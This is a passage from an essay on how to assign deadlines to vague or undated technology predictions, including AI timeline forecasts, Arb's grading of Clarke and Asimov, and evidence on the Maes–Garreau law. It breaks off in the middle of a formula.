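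A longer reading of "the foreseeable future" also helps somebody who predicted that robots would fold laundry in that time and hurts somebody who predicted they would not, because robots have more time to succeed. A grader who chooses the reading separately for each claim can easily favour one side without noticing.

"A few thousand days" looks more exact than any of these. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used it in his essay *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024. He wrote that it was possible we would have "superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", superintelligence being AI that far exceeds human abilities. Counting from the day of publication gives these dates:

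| Reading of "a few thousand days" | Date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 days | 16 March 2030 | 5.5 years |
| 3,000 days | 10 December 2032 | 8.2 years |
| 5,000 days | 2 June 2038 | 13.7 years |

The range from 2,000 to 5,000 days covers more than eight years. If "a few" could be any single digit, as in the German labelling scheme, the range would run from June 2027 to May 2049. Altman's phrase means much the same as "in five to fourteen years", but days make the wait sound shorter. On 5 December 2026, only 803 days had passed since the prediction, so it is unresolved on every reading.

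Altman said only that superintelligence was possible within a few thousand days, and added, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". He was confident that it would arrive, but not that it would arrive in that time. If it has not arrived by June 2038, nothing in his sentence will have turned out false. Luu, who leaves out statements that something "may" happen, would presumably not score it. A grader who does score it should say that the verdict is on a bolder claim, that superintelligence *will* arrive within a few thousand days.

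### Two coding rules for the same AI predictions

Arguing over wording like this is workable for one prediction, but grading a hundred requires a rule. Two groups have applied different rules to largely the same collection of AI predictions, so we can see how much the choice of rule matters.

The first was Armstrong and Sotala, whose 95 dated predictions came from a larger set of 257 statements about AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, which he called the "median" estimate for human-level AI. His procedure was as follows:

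- If the predictor gave a range, he took its midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year.
- If the source reported several experts, he took the median expert's prediction.
- If the predictor gave a date only for something below or above human level, he used that date without adjusting it.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" could mean either a range or an end date, so they did not fit the procedure. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and decided case by case. In *AI timeline predictions* (2012), his account of the work, he says he made "somewhat arbitrary choices and judgement calls" and that some biases will have crept in. He invites readers to download the data and make their own estimates.

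Suppose somebody said in 1993 that human-level AI would arrive "within thirty years". We could read this as a range from 1993 to 2023, with a midpoint of 2008, or as an end date of 2023. If the AI had arrived in 2015, it would have been seven years later than the midpoint but eight years earlier than the end date.

The example resembles a real prediction. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which gives a deadline of 2023. Later in the essay he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. That range has its midpoint in 2017 and ends seven years after the deadline from the more famous sentence. Reading a few more paragraphs of a source can therefore change the date as much as changing the rule.

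The midpoint rule can give a sensible date. It turns Karnofsky's "this century", written in 2021, into 2060, and in the same passage he put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50 per cent. But for "within thirty years", the end date seems more natural. The football tweets support this a little, since people who wrote that there was less than an hour to go were typically 53 minutes from kick-off, rather than the 30 that the midpoint rule would give. The support is limited because they knew when the match would start, while someone predicting an invention doesn't know when it will arrive.

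Taking midpoints also systematically moves predictions towards the present. "Within forty years" becomes 20 years away and "within fifty years" becomes 25. One of Armstrong and Sotala's main findings was that predictors favour dates 15 to 25 years ahead. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. If Armstrong treated many "within" phrases as ranges, his rule produced part of that cluster. He decided these cases individually, so the effect could also be small.

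The second group was AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which commissioned the original collection. Each statement in the dataset gets one or both of two dates, based on what it implies about when human-level AI will exist. The *minimum probable year* is the earliest year in which such AI is more likely than not to exist, and the *maximum improbable year* is the latest year in which it is less likely than not to exist. The table shows how this works, with the 1993 example added.

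| Statement | Minimum probable year | Maximum improbable year |
|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | None | 2080 |
| AI will arrive within thirty years (said in 1993) | 2023 | None |
| AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 | 3000 | None |

The rule is to record what the predictor committed to and leave the rest blank. It also covers a sceptic's prediction that AI will not exist by 2080, which gives a date but no estimate of when AI will arrive.

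AI Impacts objected that the midpoint method can put the predictions "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the people making them probably mean nearly the same thing. The objection seems right, because few people choose between "in" and "within" carefully enough to justify that difference.

But AI Impacts also admits a weakness in its rule, shown in the last row of the table. Someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 almost certainly thinks it will probably exist much earlier, but the rule still records 3000. The same error occurs on a smaller scale whenever an interviewer picks the year. If someone who expects AI by 2020 is asked whether it will exist by 2060 and says yes, the rule records 2060. The minimum probable years are therefore upper limits, and the dates by which people actually thought AI more likely than not are somewhat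 earlier.

AI Impacts also changed the collection, which went from 95 predictions to 65. It removed the summary results of large surveys, duplicates, repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years, and statements that were not really about general AI. It also added a few that were missing. Its summary separates the effect of these changes from the effect of the rule:

| | Armstrong and Sotala's rule, original data | Armstrong and Sotala's rule, revised data | Minimum probable year | Maximum improbable year |
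|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |

Changing the data while keeping Armstrong and Sotala's rule moves the mean by six years and leaves the median unchanged. Changing the rule on the revised data moves the median by three or seven years and the mean by 21. A few very distant dates probably cause most of that 21-year shift. In a set of 65 predictions, recording one prediction as 3000 instead of 2100 adds about 14 years to the mean without changing the median. AI Impacts itself calls the means "fairly meaningless".

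A seven-year difference can still change whether a prediction counts as overdue. If a grader treated these years as deadlines and checked the collection in 2033, the typical prediction would be three years overdue under Armstrong and Sotala's rule but have four years left under the minimum probable year. Both groups also used their dates to test whether people expect AI within their own lifetimes, and a few years could change the results of that test too.

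Treating the years as deadlines is questionable. A median estimate is the date by which the predictor thinks the event has an even chance of happening. Even if a forecaster's medians are perfectly calibrated, half of the events will happen later, so a grader who uses the medians as deadlines will mark half of the predictions wrong. The end date of a "within" phrase is different, because the predictor offered it as a limit. Medians suited Armstrong and Sotala's purpose, which was to compare opinions, but their spreadsheet is not a ready-made list of deadlines.

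### Forecasters who had to date their own words

Predictors themselves may not be able to say what date they meant. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project wanted to correct news reports about how its forecasts had changed since its scenario *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, reviewed public statements that he and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had made since 2018. He tried to assign each statement a median year for the arrival of AGI, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

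| Kokotajlo's statement | Median that Lifland recorded |
|---|---|
| 2018: 30 per cent chance by 2040 | "Maybe" 2070 |
| Early 2020: 40 per cent chance by 2040 | "Maybe" 2050 |
| February 2024: even chance in about three years | 2027 |
| August 2025: around the end of 2029 | 2030.0 |

When a statement gave only a year, Lifland set the median at the middle of that year, so "2030" became 2030.5. This is off by six months at most. The first two rows are much less certain, because a 30 per cent chance by 2040 does not determine when the chance reaches 50 per cent.

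AI Futures Project gives no formula for these two, but we can try a simple one. Assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it has not yet arrived. If the chance of no AGI in the 22 years from 2018 to 2040 is 0.7, the chance of none in *n* years is 0.7<sup>*n*/22</sup>. This falls to one half when

*n* = 22 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.7 ≈ 43,

which puts the median at 2061, nine years before Lifland's figure. The same calculation for the 2020 statement gives 2047 instead of 2050. Lifland's later dates would make sense if Kokotajlo thought that AGI would either come fairly soon or prove very hard. Nothing in the number he gave in 2018 settles which is right.

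Kokotajlo remembered that from 2013 to 2017 he thought AGI within his lifetime was plausible, but he and Lifland could find no figures for those years. Lifland entered "unknown" instead of inventing a date, although he could have asked Kokotajlo for his best guess. That was probably wise, because people's memory of their own vague words easily shifts towards what they believe now.

The news reports had made a mistake with a different kind of date. The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' mode, the single most likely year. Several articles compared it with a date from the group's new forecasting model, run with the median value of each input, and *The Washington Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. His median in January 2026 was December 2030, which looks like a delay of about three and a half years if 2027 is taken as mid-2027, following Lifland's convention. But Kokotajlo's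 median when the scenario came out was 2028, so his forecast had moved by about two and a half years.

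## Taking a deadline from the context or from a fixed rule

Many undated claims don't contain even a vague word like "soon". In *Profiles of the Future*, a book from the early 1960s, Arthur C. Clarke wrote that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate "a world away from their patients". Nothing in the sentence indicates when. To set a deadline, a grader has to find one elsewhere in the book or apply a fixed rule.

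### Clues outside the sentence

The best clue to a missing deadline is usually the period that the book or report covers. Clarke's 1986 book *July 20, 2019* describes life on the fiftieth anniversary of the first moon landing. Many of its predictions have no date of their own, so Arb used the date in the title in its public spreadsheet of grades for Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein.

Official forecasts often have such titles too. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded predictions from sixteen long-range reports. Nine have their final year in the title, and that year is 2000 in eight of the nine. One of the eight is Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), whose subtitle also gives the period as "the Next Thirty-three Years". If Kahn and Wiener wrote that a machine would be common, it is fair to hold them to 2000, because that was the year they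 chose to describe.

A title is weaker evidence than the words of the claim itself. Clarke's 1986 book describes 8mm video as the home-movie medium "of the near future", and Arb gave this claim a deadline of 2019, as it did the claims around it. In the rulebook that Mullins published, "near future" means one to five years, which would make the deadline 1991 at the latest. The later date doesn't necessarily help Clarke, because many families owned 8mm camcorders in 1991 but were filming on their phones by 2019. Arb marked the claim right, apparently because its grader took it to mean that 8mm would have little use outside home movies. When a claim is about what people will be using, the grader has to decide whether it must come true by the chosen year or be true in that year.

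Authors also make predictions about times outside the period their book covers. Arb originally dated Asimov's prediction of permanent cities in space to 2000, because Asimov had written most of the book as a history of the world up to that year. In the comments on *the track record of futurists seems fine*, a reader asked why Asimov, writing in 1990, had expected space cities within ten years, which seemed much wilder than his other predictions. Arb's data collector checked the book, found that the section mentioned no date closer than 3000, and reclassified the prediction as unresolved.

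The correction was right, but the reader noticed the date only because it made Asimov look foolish. If people had been living in space cities by 2000, the same mistaken date would have made the prediction look brilliant, and probably nobody would have checked it. Hindsight can distort a record in this way even when every correction is fair.

If a book covers no particular period, the grader can look at dates the predictor gave nearby. In 1964 Clarke repeated his idea about surgery on the BBC programme *Horizon*, saying that "one day" brain surgeons in Edinburgh might operate on distant patients, as Big Issue reports. In the same broadcast he said that people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London, "perhaps only fifty years from now". Both claims depend on fast long-distance communication, so 2014 is a reasonable deadline for the surgery prediction too. But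 Karnofsky's *the track record of futurists seems fine* lists the Bali claim as a prediction about 2000, presumably because of something else Clarke said in the broadcast.

Surgeons first operated across the Atlantic in 2001. If we accept that operation as the event, Clarke's claim fails with a deadline of 2000 but passes with one of 2014, and a grader who knows about the 2001 operation can easily find reasons for either deadline. A nearby date is also worth borrowing only if the two claims depend on the same advance. We can't infer when Clarke expected remote surgery from his 1949 prediction of robot explorers all over Mars, which Karnofsky dates to 1983.

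The decision the audience faced is a less direct clue to the deadline. Clarke warned in his 1986 book that engineers were working on "computers that program computers", and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain as such machines came on the market. A programmer reading this would have wanted to know whether the job would last. Somebody aged 25 in 1986 would turn 65 in 2026, so the warning could help them if it came true by about then, but not if it came true in 2100. Arb used the book's date of 2019 and marked the claim wrong. GitHub's Copilot, which writes code, went on general sale in 2022, so the outcome would be at least debatable with a 2026 deadline.

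This kind of clue gives the latest date at which the prediction could have helped its readers, but it doesn't show when the predictor expected the event. A grader can also easily change that date, because a book has readers of different ages. A grader who wanted a stricter deadline could instead have picked a programmer who was 45 in 1986 and would have reached 65 in 2006.

### A default horizon

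When the context offers nothing, the grader can fall back on a *default horizon*, one fixed number of years for every undated claim in a collection. Arb used a separate default for each author. Most of the predictions had no clear date, Karnofsky explains in *the track record of futurists seems fine*, and for these Arb generally filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. If the author made *n* dated predictions, and made prediction *i* in year *t*<sub>i</sub> about year *d*<sub>i</sub>, the default horizon is

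*H* = [(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>1</sub>) + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>) + … + (*d*<sub>n</sub> − *t*<sub>n</sub>)] / *n*

An undated prediction from year *t* then gets the imputed deadline *t* + *H*.

The spreadsheet has one column for the target year and another for the imputed year. When Arb had a date from Clarke's words or from the context, it entered the date in both. Otherwise it left the target year blank and put the default in the other column. Four of Clarke's claims illustrate this:

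| Claim | Year made | Target year | Imputed year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons will operate "a world away" | 1960 | Blank | 1997 | Wrong |
| Machines may build solid objects in three dimensions | 1960 | Blank | 1997 | Right |
| Even the bulkiest freight may go by air | 1960 | 2020 | 2020 | Wrong |
| Rocket exhaust may reach 4 to 4.5 km per second | 1950 | 2000 | 2000 | Right |

The default for Clarke was therefore about 37 years. *Profiles of the Future* came out in 1962, and counting from then would move the deadline to 1999. The air-freight claim comes from the same book and is just as open-ended, with phrases like "one day" and "the time may come", yet it has a target year of 2020. Arb may have found that date elsewhere in the book, but nothing in the passage justifies allowing freight 23 years longer than surgery.

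Clarke compared his machine for building solid objects to a loom that would weave matter in three dimensions, "from the atoms upwards". Companies were selling 3D printers by the late 1980s, so the claim passes with any default deadline of thirty years or more. A strict grader could object that these printers don't work with atoms, but changing the deadline would not answer that objection. Mullins would have excluded the claim because Clarke wrote only that we "may" have such machines.

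The surgery claim misses its imputed deadline by four years. *Transatlantic robot-assisted telesurgery* (Marescaux, Gagner and colleagues, 2001) described an operation on 7 September 2001 in which surgeons in New York controlled a robot that removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The Scientist's *Surgeons have the gall to operate across the Atlantic* (2001) called it the first complete operation by telesurgery. The operation would have met Clarke's deadline if the default had been 41 years, which would have put the deadline at the end of 2001.

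The claim might still fail with a later deadline. Clarke went on to say that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists, and Arb's note on the verdict reads "Rare and dodgy". The grader was objecting to how little remote surgery had spread and how poorly it worked, and could have made the same objection with any deadline up to 2022, when Arb published its results.

The 2001 operation was far from routine hospital care. Science News' *Oceans apart, but surgery succeeds* reported that two surgeons stood by near the patient. CancerNetwork reported that the equipment was expensive, that the surgeon had no sense of touch and that fast enough connections were not available everywhere. The choice between 1997 and 2001 matters only if a grader thinks Clarke was predicting the first such operation.

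### How much depends on the average

Small changes in the sample of dated claims can move a default by more than four years. The four dated Clarke predictions that Karnofsky quotes as examples have horizons of 36, 50, 50 and 34 years. Their average of 42.5 years would put the surgery deadline in the middle of 2002, about nine months after the operation. Four examples can't replace Arb's full set, but the underlying dates are also uncertain. Karnofsky lists one of the four, about factories that extract metals from the sea, as a prediction about 2010, although it contains the words "perhaps before the end of this century".

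The rule also assumes that predictors have similar horizons in mind whether or not they give a date, which seems doubtful. People are probably more likely to name a year for something they think is close and to write "one day" about something further off. If so, the average horizon of dated predictions is too short for undated ones, and the rule will unfairly mark some of them as failed. The error could go the other way for a writer who uses round years like 2000 for grand visions and leaves small, near-term predictions undated.

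Using a separate average for each author can give identical predictions different deadlines. Suppose two people wrote in 1960 that surgeons would one day operate by radio. If one person's dated predictions were for 15 years ahead on average and the other's were for 45, the deadlines would be 1975 and 2005. The 2001 remote operation would then make the first person wrong and the second right. A single default for everybody would avoid this, but it would ignore how far ahead each writer tends to predict. In either case, a median would be safer than a mean, which a single very distant date can distort.

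In Arb's spreadsheet, the horizon also affects how many points a correct claim earns. Each row has a score, which is the product of four numbers:

score = subject weight × log<sub>10</sub>(horizon) × (difficulty / 5) × (grade / 2)

The subject weight is 1 for a claim purely about technology, 0.66 for one partly about economics and 0.33 for one partly about culture. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5, and the grade is 2 for right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 for wrong. Clarke's prediction of solid-object machines has a difficulty of 3 and scores 0.94. It would have scored 1.07 with a default deadline of 60 years.

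Extra credit for long horizons makes sense when the predictor chose the date, since it is harder to see fifty years ahead than five. When the date is imputed, a longer default gives the predictor more time to be right, so the bonus, though only about 13 per cent in this example, goes to claims that the default has already made easier to satisfy.

Karnofsky's published percentages don't use this score. He used the dates mainly as a filter, ignoring the few predictions with horizons under thirty years. Clarke's undated claims pass the filter because they received a default of 37 years. If his dated predictions had averaged 29 years, the filter would have removed all of those undated claims, even though their wording and outcomes would have been the same. The mistaken date for Asimov's space cities can't have affected Karnofsky's percentages, because ten years was too short to count.

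Karnofsky's tables come closest to showing whether claims with imputed dates score better or worse than claims with real ones. To make the comparison, we take only the difficult predictions, rated 4 or 5, and separate those that were both dated and purely about technology from the rest.

| Author | Dated, purely about technology | All other difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 5 of 6 right | 5 of 15 right |
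| Clarke | 6 of 11 right | 8 of 13 right |
| Heinlein | 0 of 1 right | 1 of 16 right |

These counts leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. Asimov did much better on the dated technology claims and Clarke slightly worse, so there is no consistent pattern. The comparison can't show whether Arb's default was too generous, because there are so few claims and the subject changes along with the date.

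Another way to judge a default is to ask how often a pure guess would pass. Mullins calculated this for forecasts of a particular year, assuming that the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. If a forecast is for *t* years ahead and the grader accepts an error of up to a fraction *x* of *t* in either direction, the accepted window is 1 + 2*tx* years long, and the chance of a hit is that length divided by 59. For a 15-year forecast with a margin of 40 per cent, the chance is 13/59, or 22 per cent. Averaged over forecasts of 1 to 36 years, a guess succeeds 8 per cent of the time with a margin of 10 per cent, 21 per cent with a margin of 30 per cent, and 60 per cent with a margin of 100 per cent.

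Under the same assumption, a guess that something will happen within 20 years would be right 20/59 of the time, or 34 per cent, and a guess with Clarke's default of 37 years would be right 63 per cent of the time. Real guessers would do worse, because some of the things they predicted would never happen. Still, a hit rate of 50 per cent is more impressive with a default of 20 years than with one of 37.

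### Asking readers what the text implies

A context clue or a default horizon turns "one day" into "by 1997", which is a much bolder claim than the predictor made. The method that Lehner and colleagues devised for political forecasts avoids some of this. They still set a time window, but they don't assume that the predictor promised the event within it. They ask readers how likely the text makes the event in that window. The steps are:

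1. The researchers list the events that a document forecasts, leaving out any that depend on some other event happening first.
2. They take the time window from the document or, if it has no clear period, choose one themselves.
3. Several readers each write down the probability that the text implies for the event in that window, setting aside their own opinions. The researchers average the answers.
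4. Separate raters, who have not seen the document, research whether the event happened in the window. They answer on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "I don't know" in the middle.
5. The researchers compare the probability with the outcome. The error for one event is |*p* − *o*|, where *p* is the average inferred probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

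Nine of the fourteen documents were forecasts from Stratfor, three came from the defence publisher Jane's, and two were declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. The only documents that lacked a period were one of the two intelligence estimates and some, but not all, of a group of five Stratfor and Jane's documents from 2007.

Three people read all fourteen documents. All three gave a probability for 201 of the 237 events, and the correlation between their answers on those events was 0.70, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One reader's probabilities averaged 0.71 and another's 0.62, so some people consistently read more confidence into the same words. The readers could also differ widely over a single sentence. The estimate on Iraq described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven, and they put the implied probability at 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50.

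When two raters both gave a verdict, they agreed 79 per cent of the time. If every rater is equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, we can work out that accuracy *a* from the chance that both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.79, so *a* ≈ 0.88

A single rater therefore probably got about one verdict in eight wrong. Lehner and colleagues found that correcting for these mistakes made little difference to their results.

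For the 187 events with a verdict, the mean absolute error was 0.356, compared with 0.5 for somebody who answered 0.5 every time. An error this large is compatible with good calibration, because the documents presented most of the events as likely but not certain. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 0.75 will be right three times in four and have an expected error of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Calibration is a better test, and the documents did fairly well on it, with an average gap of 0.11 between the inferred probabilities and how often the events happened.

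Clarke's surgery claim shows how the method handles an undated prediction. Here, the event is a surgeon completing an operation on a patient on another continent. The probabilities below are invented examples of what three readers might give for windows that all start in 1960.

| Window ends | Three readers | Average | Happened? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20 | No | 0.20 |
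| 1997 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.55 | No | 0.55 |
| 2010 | 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.25 |

A grader with a strict deadline of 1980 would mark Clarke wrong, as if he had promised remote surgery within twenty years. Here the penalty for the same miss is only 0.20, because the readers didn't think he had promised it that soon. The word "certainly" commits him in the long run, so the probability should approach 1 as the window gets longer. It should also never fall, since anything that happens by 1997 has happened by 2010. Asking each reader about more than one window is useful because a reader who gives the longer window a lower probability has misunderstood the question.

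The choice of window still affects the score. If the text implies a probability near 0.5 for the chosen window, the error will be near 0.5 whether or not the event happens, so a grader could make a good forecaster look mediocre by choosing such windows. Authors can therefore be compared on mean error only if the grader uses the same events and windows for all of them.

A more serious difficulty is that the text would give readers little basis for their numbers. The political documents contained words like "likely", which people can translate into probabilities with reasonable agreement. Clarke's sentence expresses complete confidence and gives no timing, so a reader who answers 0.55 for 1997 is mostly guessing how quickly Clarke expected medicine and communications to advance. Lehner and colleagues did not test claims like this, and readers would probably agree less about them.

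Readers who know the outcome may also be influenced by it. Lehner and colleagues tested for this by comparing four Stratfor documents that people read years afterwards with three that they read in March 2011, near the start of the year the forecasts covered. If hindsight had shifted the probabilities towards the outcomes, the four older documents would have looked more accurate, but their mean error was larger (0.38 compared with 0.31). This is reassuring about political forecasts, but many of those events were obscure enough for readers to have missed or forgotten them, whereas everyone knows that there are no cities in space. The researchers recommend including some readers who know nothing about the subject.

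### Choosing the rule before the verdict

With any of these methods, the grader should set the deadline before looking at the outcome. That is impossible for famous inventions, whose outcomes the grader already knows, but the grader can still write down in advance which clues take priority. A sensible order is the wording of the claim, then dates the predictor gave for closely related claims, then the period the book covers, and a default horizon only if all of these fail. Under this order, "the near future" in Clarke's 1986 book would have had a deadline around 1991, regardless of the book's title. A stricter precaution is to blank out the invention and have someone else assign a deadline to the sentence "the time will certainly come when ____". This removes hindsight but also discards useful information, because a better lamp and a starship would warrant different deadlines.

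Several people should read each claim without seeing one another's answers. Language models make extra readings easier to get, but those readings are not automatically independent. When Spicer ran the older model GPT-4o repeatedly on the same newspaper article by Asimov, it extracted from 6 to 17 predictions. Its scores were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer adjusted the instructions a few times to bring them closer, so later agreement between the model and Arb is weaker evidence that either is right. A model trained on recent text will also have information about how most old predictions turned out.

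The grader should then publish the rule. Mullins's appendix is a good example because it covers awkward phrases as well as easy ones. Under its rules, a forecast for "the foreseeable future" needs support from the rest of the document, and a forecast that says only "in the future" is too vague to include. The team added some rules during the study as new kinds of forecast came up. This is hard to avoid, but a grader who writes a rule with one forecast in mind can shape the rule to suit that forecast, so it helps to record when each rule was added.

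Publication also lets outsiders catch mistakes. An example in the same appendix fails a forecast for 11 to 25 years ahead if the event comes 37 or more years later, although the 30 per cent margin would end at 32.5 years. Arb offered $5 for each corrected cell of its spreadsheet and kept a log of the changes. Because the imputed years have their own column, anyone who thinks 37 years is the wrong default for Clarke can replace it and regrade the claims.

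## Do people place breakthroughs within their own lifetimes?

If people usually expect the technologies they hope for to arrive before they die, a grader who finds no useful clue in the text could estimate a deadline from the predictor's age. For example, if someone wrote at 40 that machines would "one day" think, and could expect to live to 80, the deadline would be forty years after the prediction.

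In 2007, the writer Kevin Kelly proposed that favourable predictions about technology mostly fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime, a pattern he called the *Maes–Garreau law*. The evidence for it is thin, though people often repeat it as a joke about futurists.

### A talk without surviving data

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz, Austria. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, which is now usually called uploading. Rodney Brooks, who had supervised Maes as a postdoctoral researcher, described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints. He wrote that Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, plotted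 their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy, and found that the years "matched up for each of them".

Brooks's account of the talk is the only one we have. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, according to Kelly's Technium blog post *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Ars Electronica's online catalogue of the 1993 festival lists a text by Maes, but its title, "Building Artificial Creatures", suggests a different subject. We don't know how many people she included, or whether "matched up" meant within one year or within ten. A match for every person would be remarkable in any data about opinions, and Brooks may have exaggerated the result in retelling it.

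The way Maes found her predictors could also have produced some of the pattern. People who expect uploading to arrive in time for them to use it have much more reason to discuss it in public than people who expect it in 2300. AI Impacts found signs of a similar effect in predictions of human-level AI. About half of the surveys it examined gave later median dates than public statements by comparable people, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The overall difference was around a decade.

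The law is also named after the journalist Joel Garreau, who noticed the same hope while writing his book *Radical Evolution*. He suggested that it extends beyond uploading, and that once a technology seems achievable, people tend to expect it within their lifetimes.

Kelly turned these observations into a definition. The *Maes–Garreau point* is the latest date on which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and Kelly puts it one year short of the person's life expectancy. For somebody aged *a* in year *t* who can expect to live to age *L*, it is

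*t* + (*L* − *a*) − 1

A 40-year-old who made a prediction in 2007 and could expect to live to 80 would have a Maes–Garreau point of 2046. According to Kelly's law, most favourable predictions fall before this point. Kelly admitted that he hadn't checked the law against many predictions about other technologies.

Kelly also explained the law by arguing that the world is changing so fast that people struggle to imagine it after their own deaths, so they set their predictions in the part of the future they can picture. If he is right, people should place disasters within their lifetimes too. A wish to escape death, by contrast, should affect only welcome technologies, and mainly those that could save the predictor. Kelly limits his law to favourable predictions, which fits the wish to escape death better than it fits his argument about imagination.

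AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* uses this difference to explain how Maes could have been right about uploading even if the law fails for human-level AI. Uploading might directly save a person from death, whereas human-level AI would not. This is a fair point, but it doesn't apply to Maes's colleagues. Kelly reports that they expected the first superhuman AI to develop uploading almost immediately, so for them the two dates were nearly the same.

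### Before death, or just before it

People use the name "Maes-Garreau law" for two claims. The weak form is that the predicted date falls before the predictor dies, which is what Kelly's wording requires. The strong form is that the date falls shortly before the predictor dies, which is what Brooks says Maes found. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 and predicts AI within ten years fits the weak form but not the strong one, because the predicted date is at least forty years before their expected death.

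The weak form can be true even if nobody thinks about death when making predictions. Most people who predict technology have decades left to live, and many of their predictions are about the next few decades. If everyone predicted AI in twenty years, everyone under 60 who lives to 80 would fit the weak form. The share of predictions that fall within the predictor's lifetime therefore means little unless we compare it with the share we would expect if age had no influence on the predicted date.

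A reader of *AI timeline predictions* suggested finding this rate by pairing the real ages with the real predictions at random. We can try this method on five invented people who all expect to live to 80 and five invented horizons of 10, 20, 25, 35 and 60 years, which give 25 possible pairs.

| Age | Years left | Horizons that end by the expected death | Horizons that end within five years of it |
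|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 10, 20, 25, 35 | None |
| 40 | 40 | 10, 20, 25, 35 | 35 |
| 50 | 30 | 10, 20, 25 | 25, 35 |
| 60 | 20 | 10, 20 | 20, 25 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In 14 of the 25 pairs, or 56 per cent, the breakthrough arrives within the predictor's lifetime. A researcher could therefore report that most predictions in such a group obey the law, even though age had no effect on them. The comparison rate for the strong form is 6 of 25, or 24 per cent. Only a result well above these rates would be evidence that people adjust their predictions to their own lifespans.

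### Counting the predictions

Kelly's own evidence was a chart of predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to foresee. With a researcher's help, he gathered all the predictions he could find and the predictors' birthdates. According to The Technium, half of the predictions placed the Singularity before the predictor's death, "assuming they live to be 100".

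Kelly's figure of one half is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, and he reached it only by giving everyone thirty more years than Maes had. He also gave no comparison rate.

Kaj Sotala, who later co-wrote the 2012 paper on AI predictions with Stuart Armstrong, made a better check in the comments on *AI timeline predictions*. He assumed a lifespan of 80 and found 65 predictions of human-level AI that he could compare with the predictor's expected lifetime. The predicted date fell within it in 31 cases. Some people had made several predictions, so he also counted only the earliest from each person. Of these 46 predictions, 19 (41 per cent) fell within the predictor's expected lifetime.

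Sotala then calculated the gap between the predicted date and the expected death for 37 people. For only six of them, or 16 per cent, the two dates were within five years of each other. He listed all 37, so we can recalculate the gaps for an assumed lifespan of 70, as in Maes's talk, or 100, as in Kelly's chart. Each extra year of assumed lifespan moves every gap by a year.

| Assumed lifespan | AI arrives by the expected death | AI arrives within five years of it |
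|---|---|---|
| 70 | 11 of 37 (30%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| 80 | 18 of 37 (49%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| 100 | 27 of 37 (73%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |

The figures for 70 and 100 are approximate because Sotala treated people already over 80 as having reached the end of their expected lives, so changing the assumed lifespan would shift their gaps by a different amount than other people's. Even so, whether the weak form passes clearly depends on the assumed lifespan. With the same people and predictions, it fails badly at 70 and passes easily at 100. The strong form does poorly at every lifespan, since fewer than a quarter of the predictions fall close to the expected death.

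One detail in Sotala's list gives the strong form slightly more support. Assuming a lifespan of 80, nine of the 37 predictions fall in the year of the predictor's expected death or the ten years before it. If the 21 predictions within twenty years either side of expected death were spread evenly, five or six would fall in that period. But the excess is only three or four predictions, and we chose the period after looking at the data, which makes a coincidence much more likely.

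The 2012 paper used a larger set of 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Of these, 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In a section headed "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", the paper concludes that the data do not support the law.

The conclusion seems right for the strong form, but the paper gives no comparison rate either. Its plot runs from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after. If all 55 predictions were spread evenly over that period, about ten would fall within five years of death, so 12 is close to what we would expect without the law. The reader who suggested random pairing asked whether the earlier data looked like chance, and Sotala replied that they roughly did, though he was judging from a scatter plot and did not run the test.

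### Age and time to AI

A different test avoids having to choose a lifespan. If people place AI just before their own deaths, older people should predict that it will come sooner. Suppose that everyone has the same expected lifespan *L* and predicts AI for the year of their death, give or take an error *e* that has nothing to do with age. A person aged *a* then predicts a horizon of

*h* = *L* − *a* + *e*

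The correlation between age and horizon depends only on how widely the ages and the errors vary. If their standard deviations are *s*<sub>a</sub> and *s*<sub>e</sub>, it is

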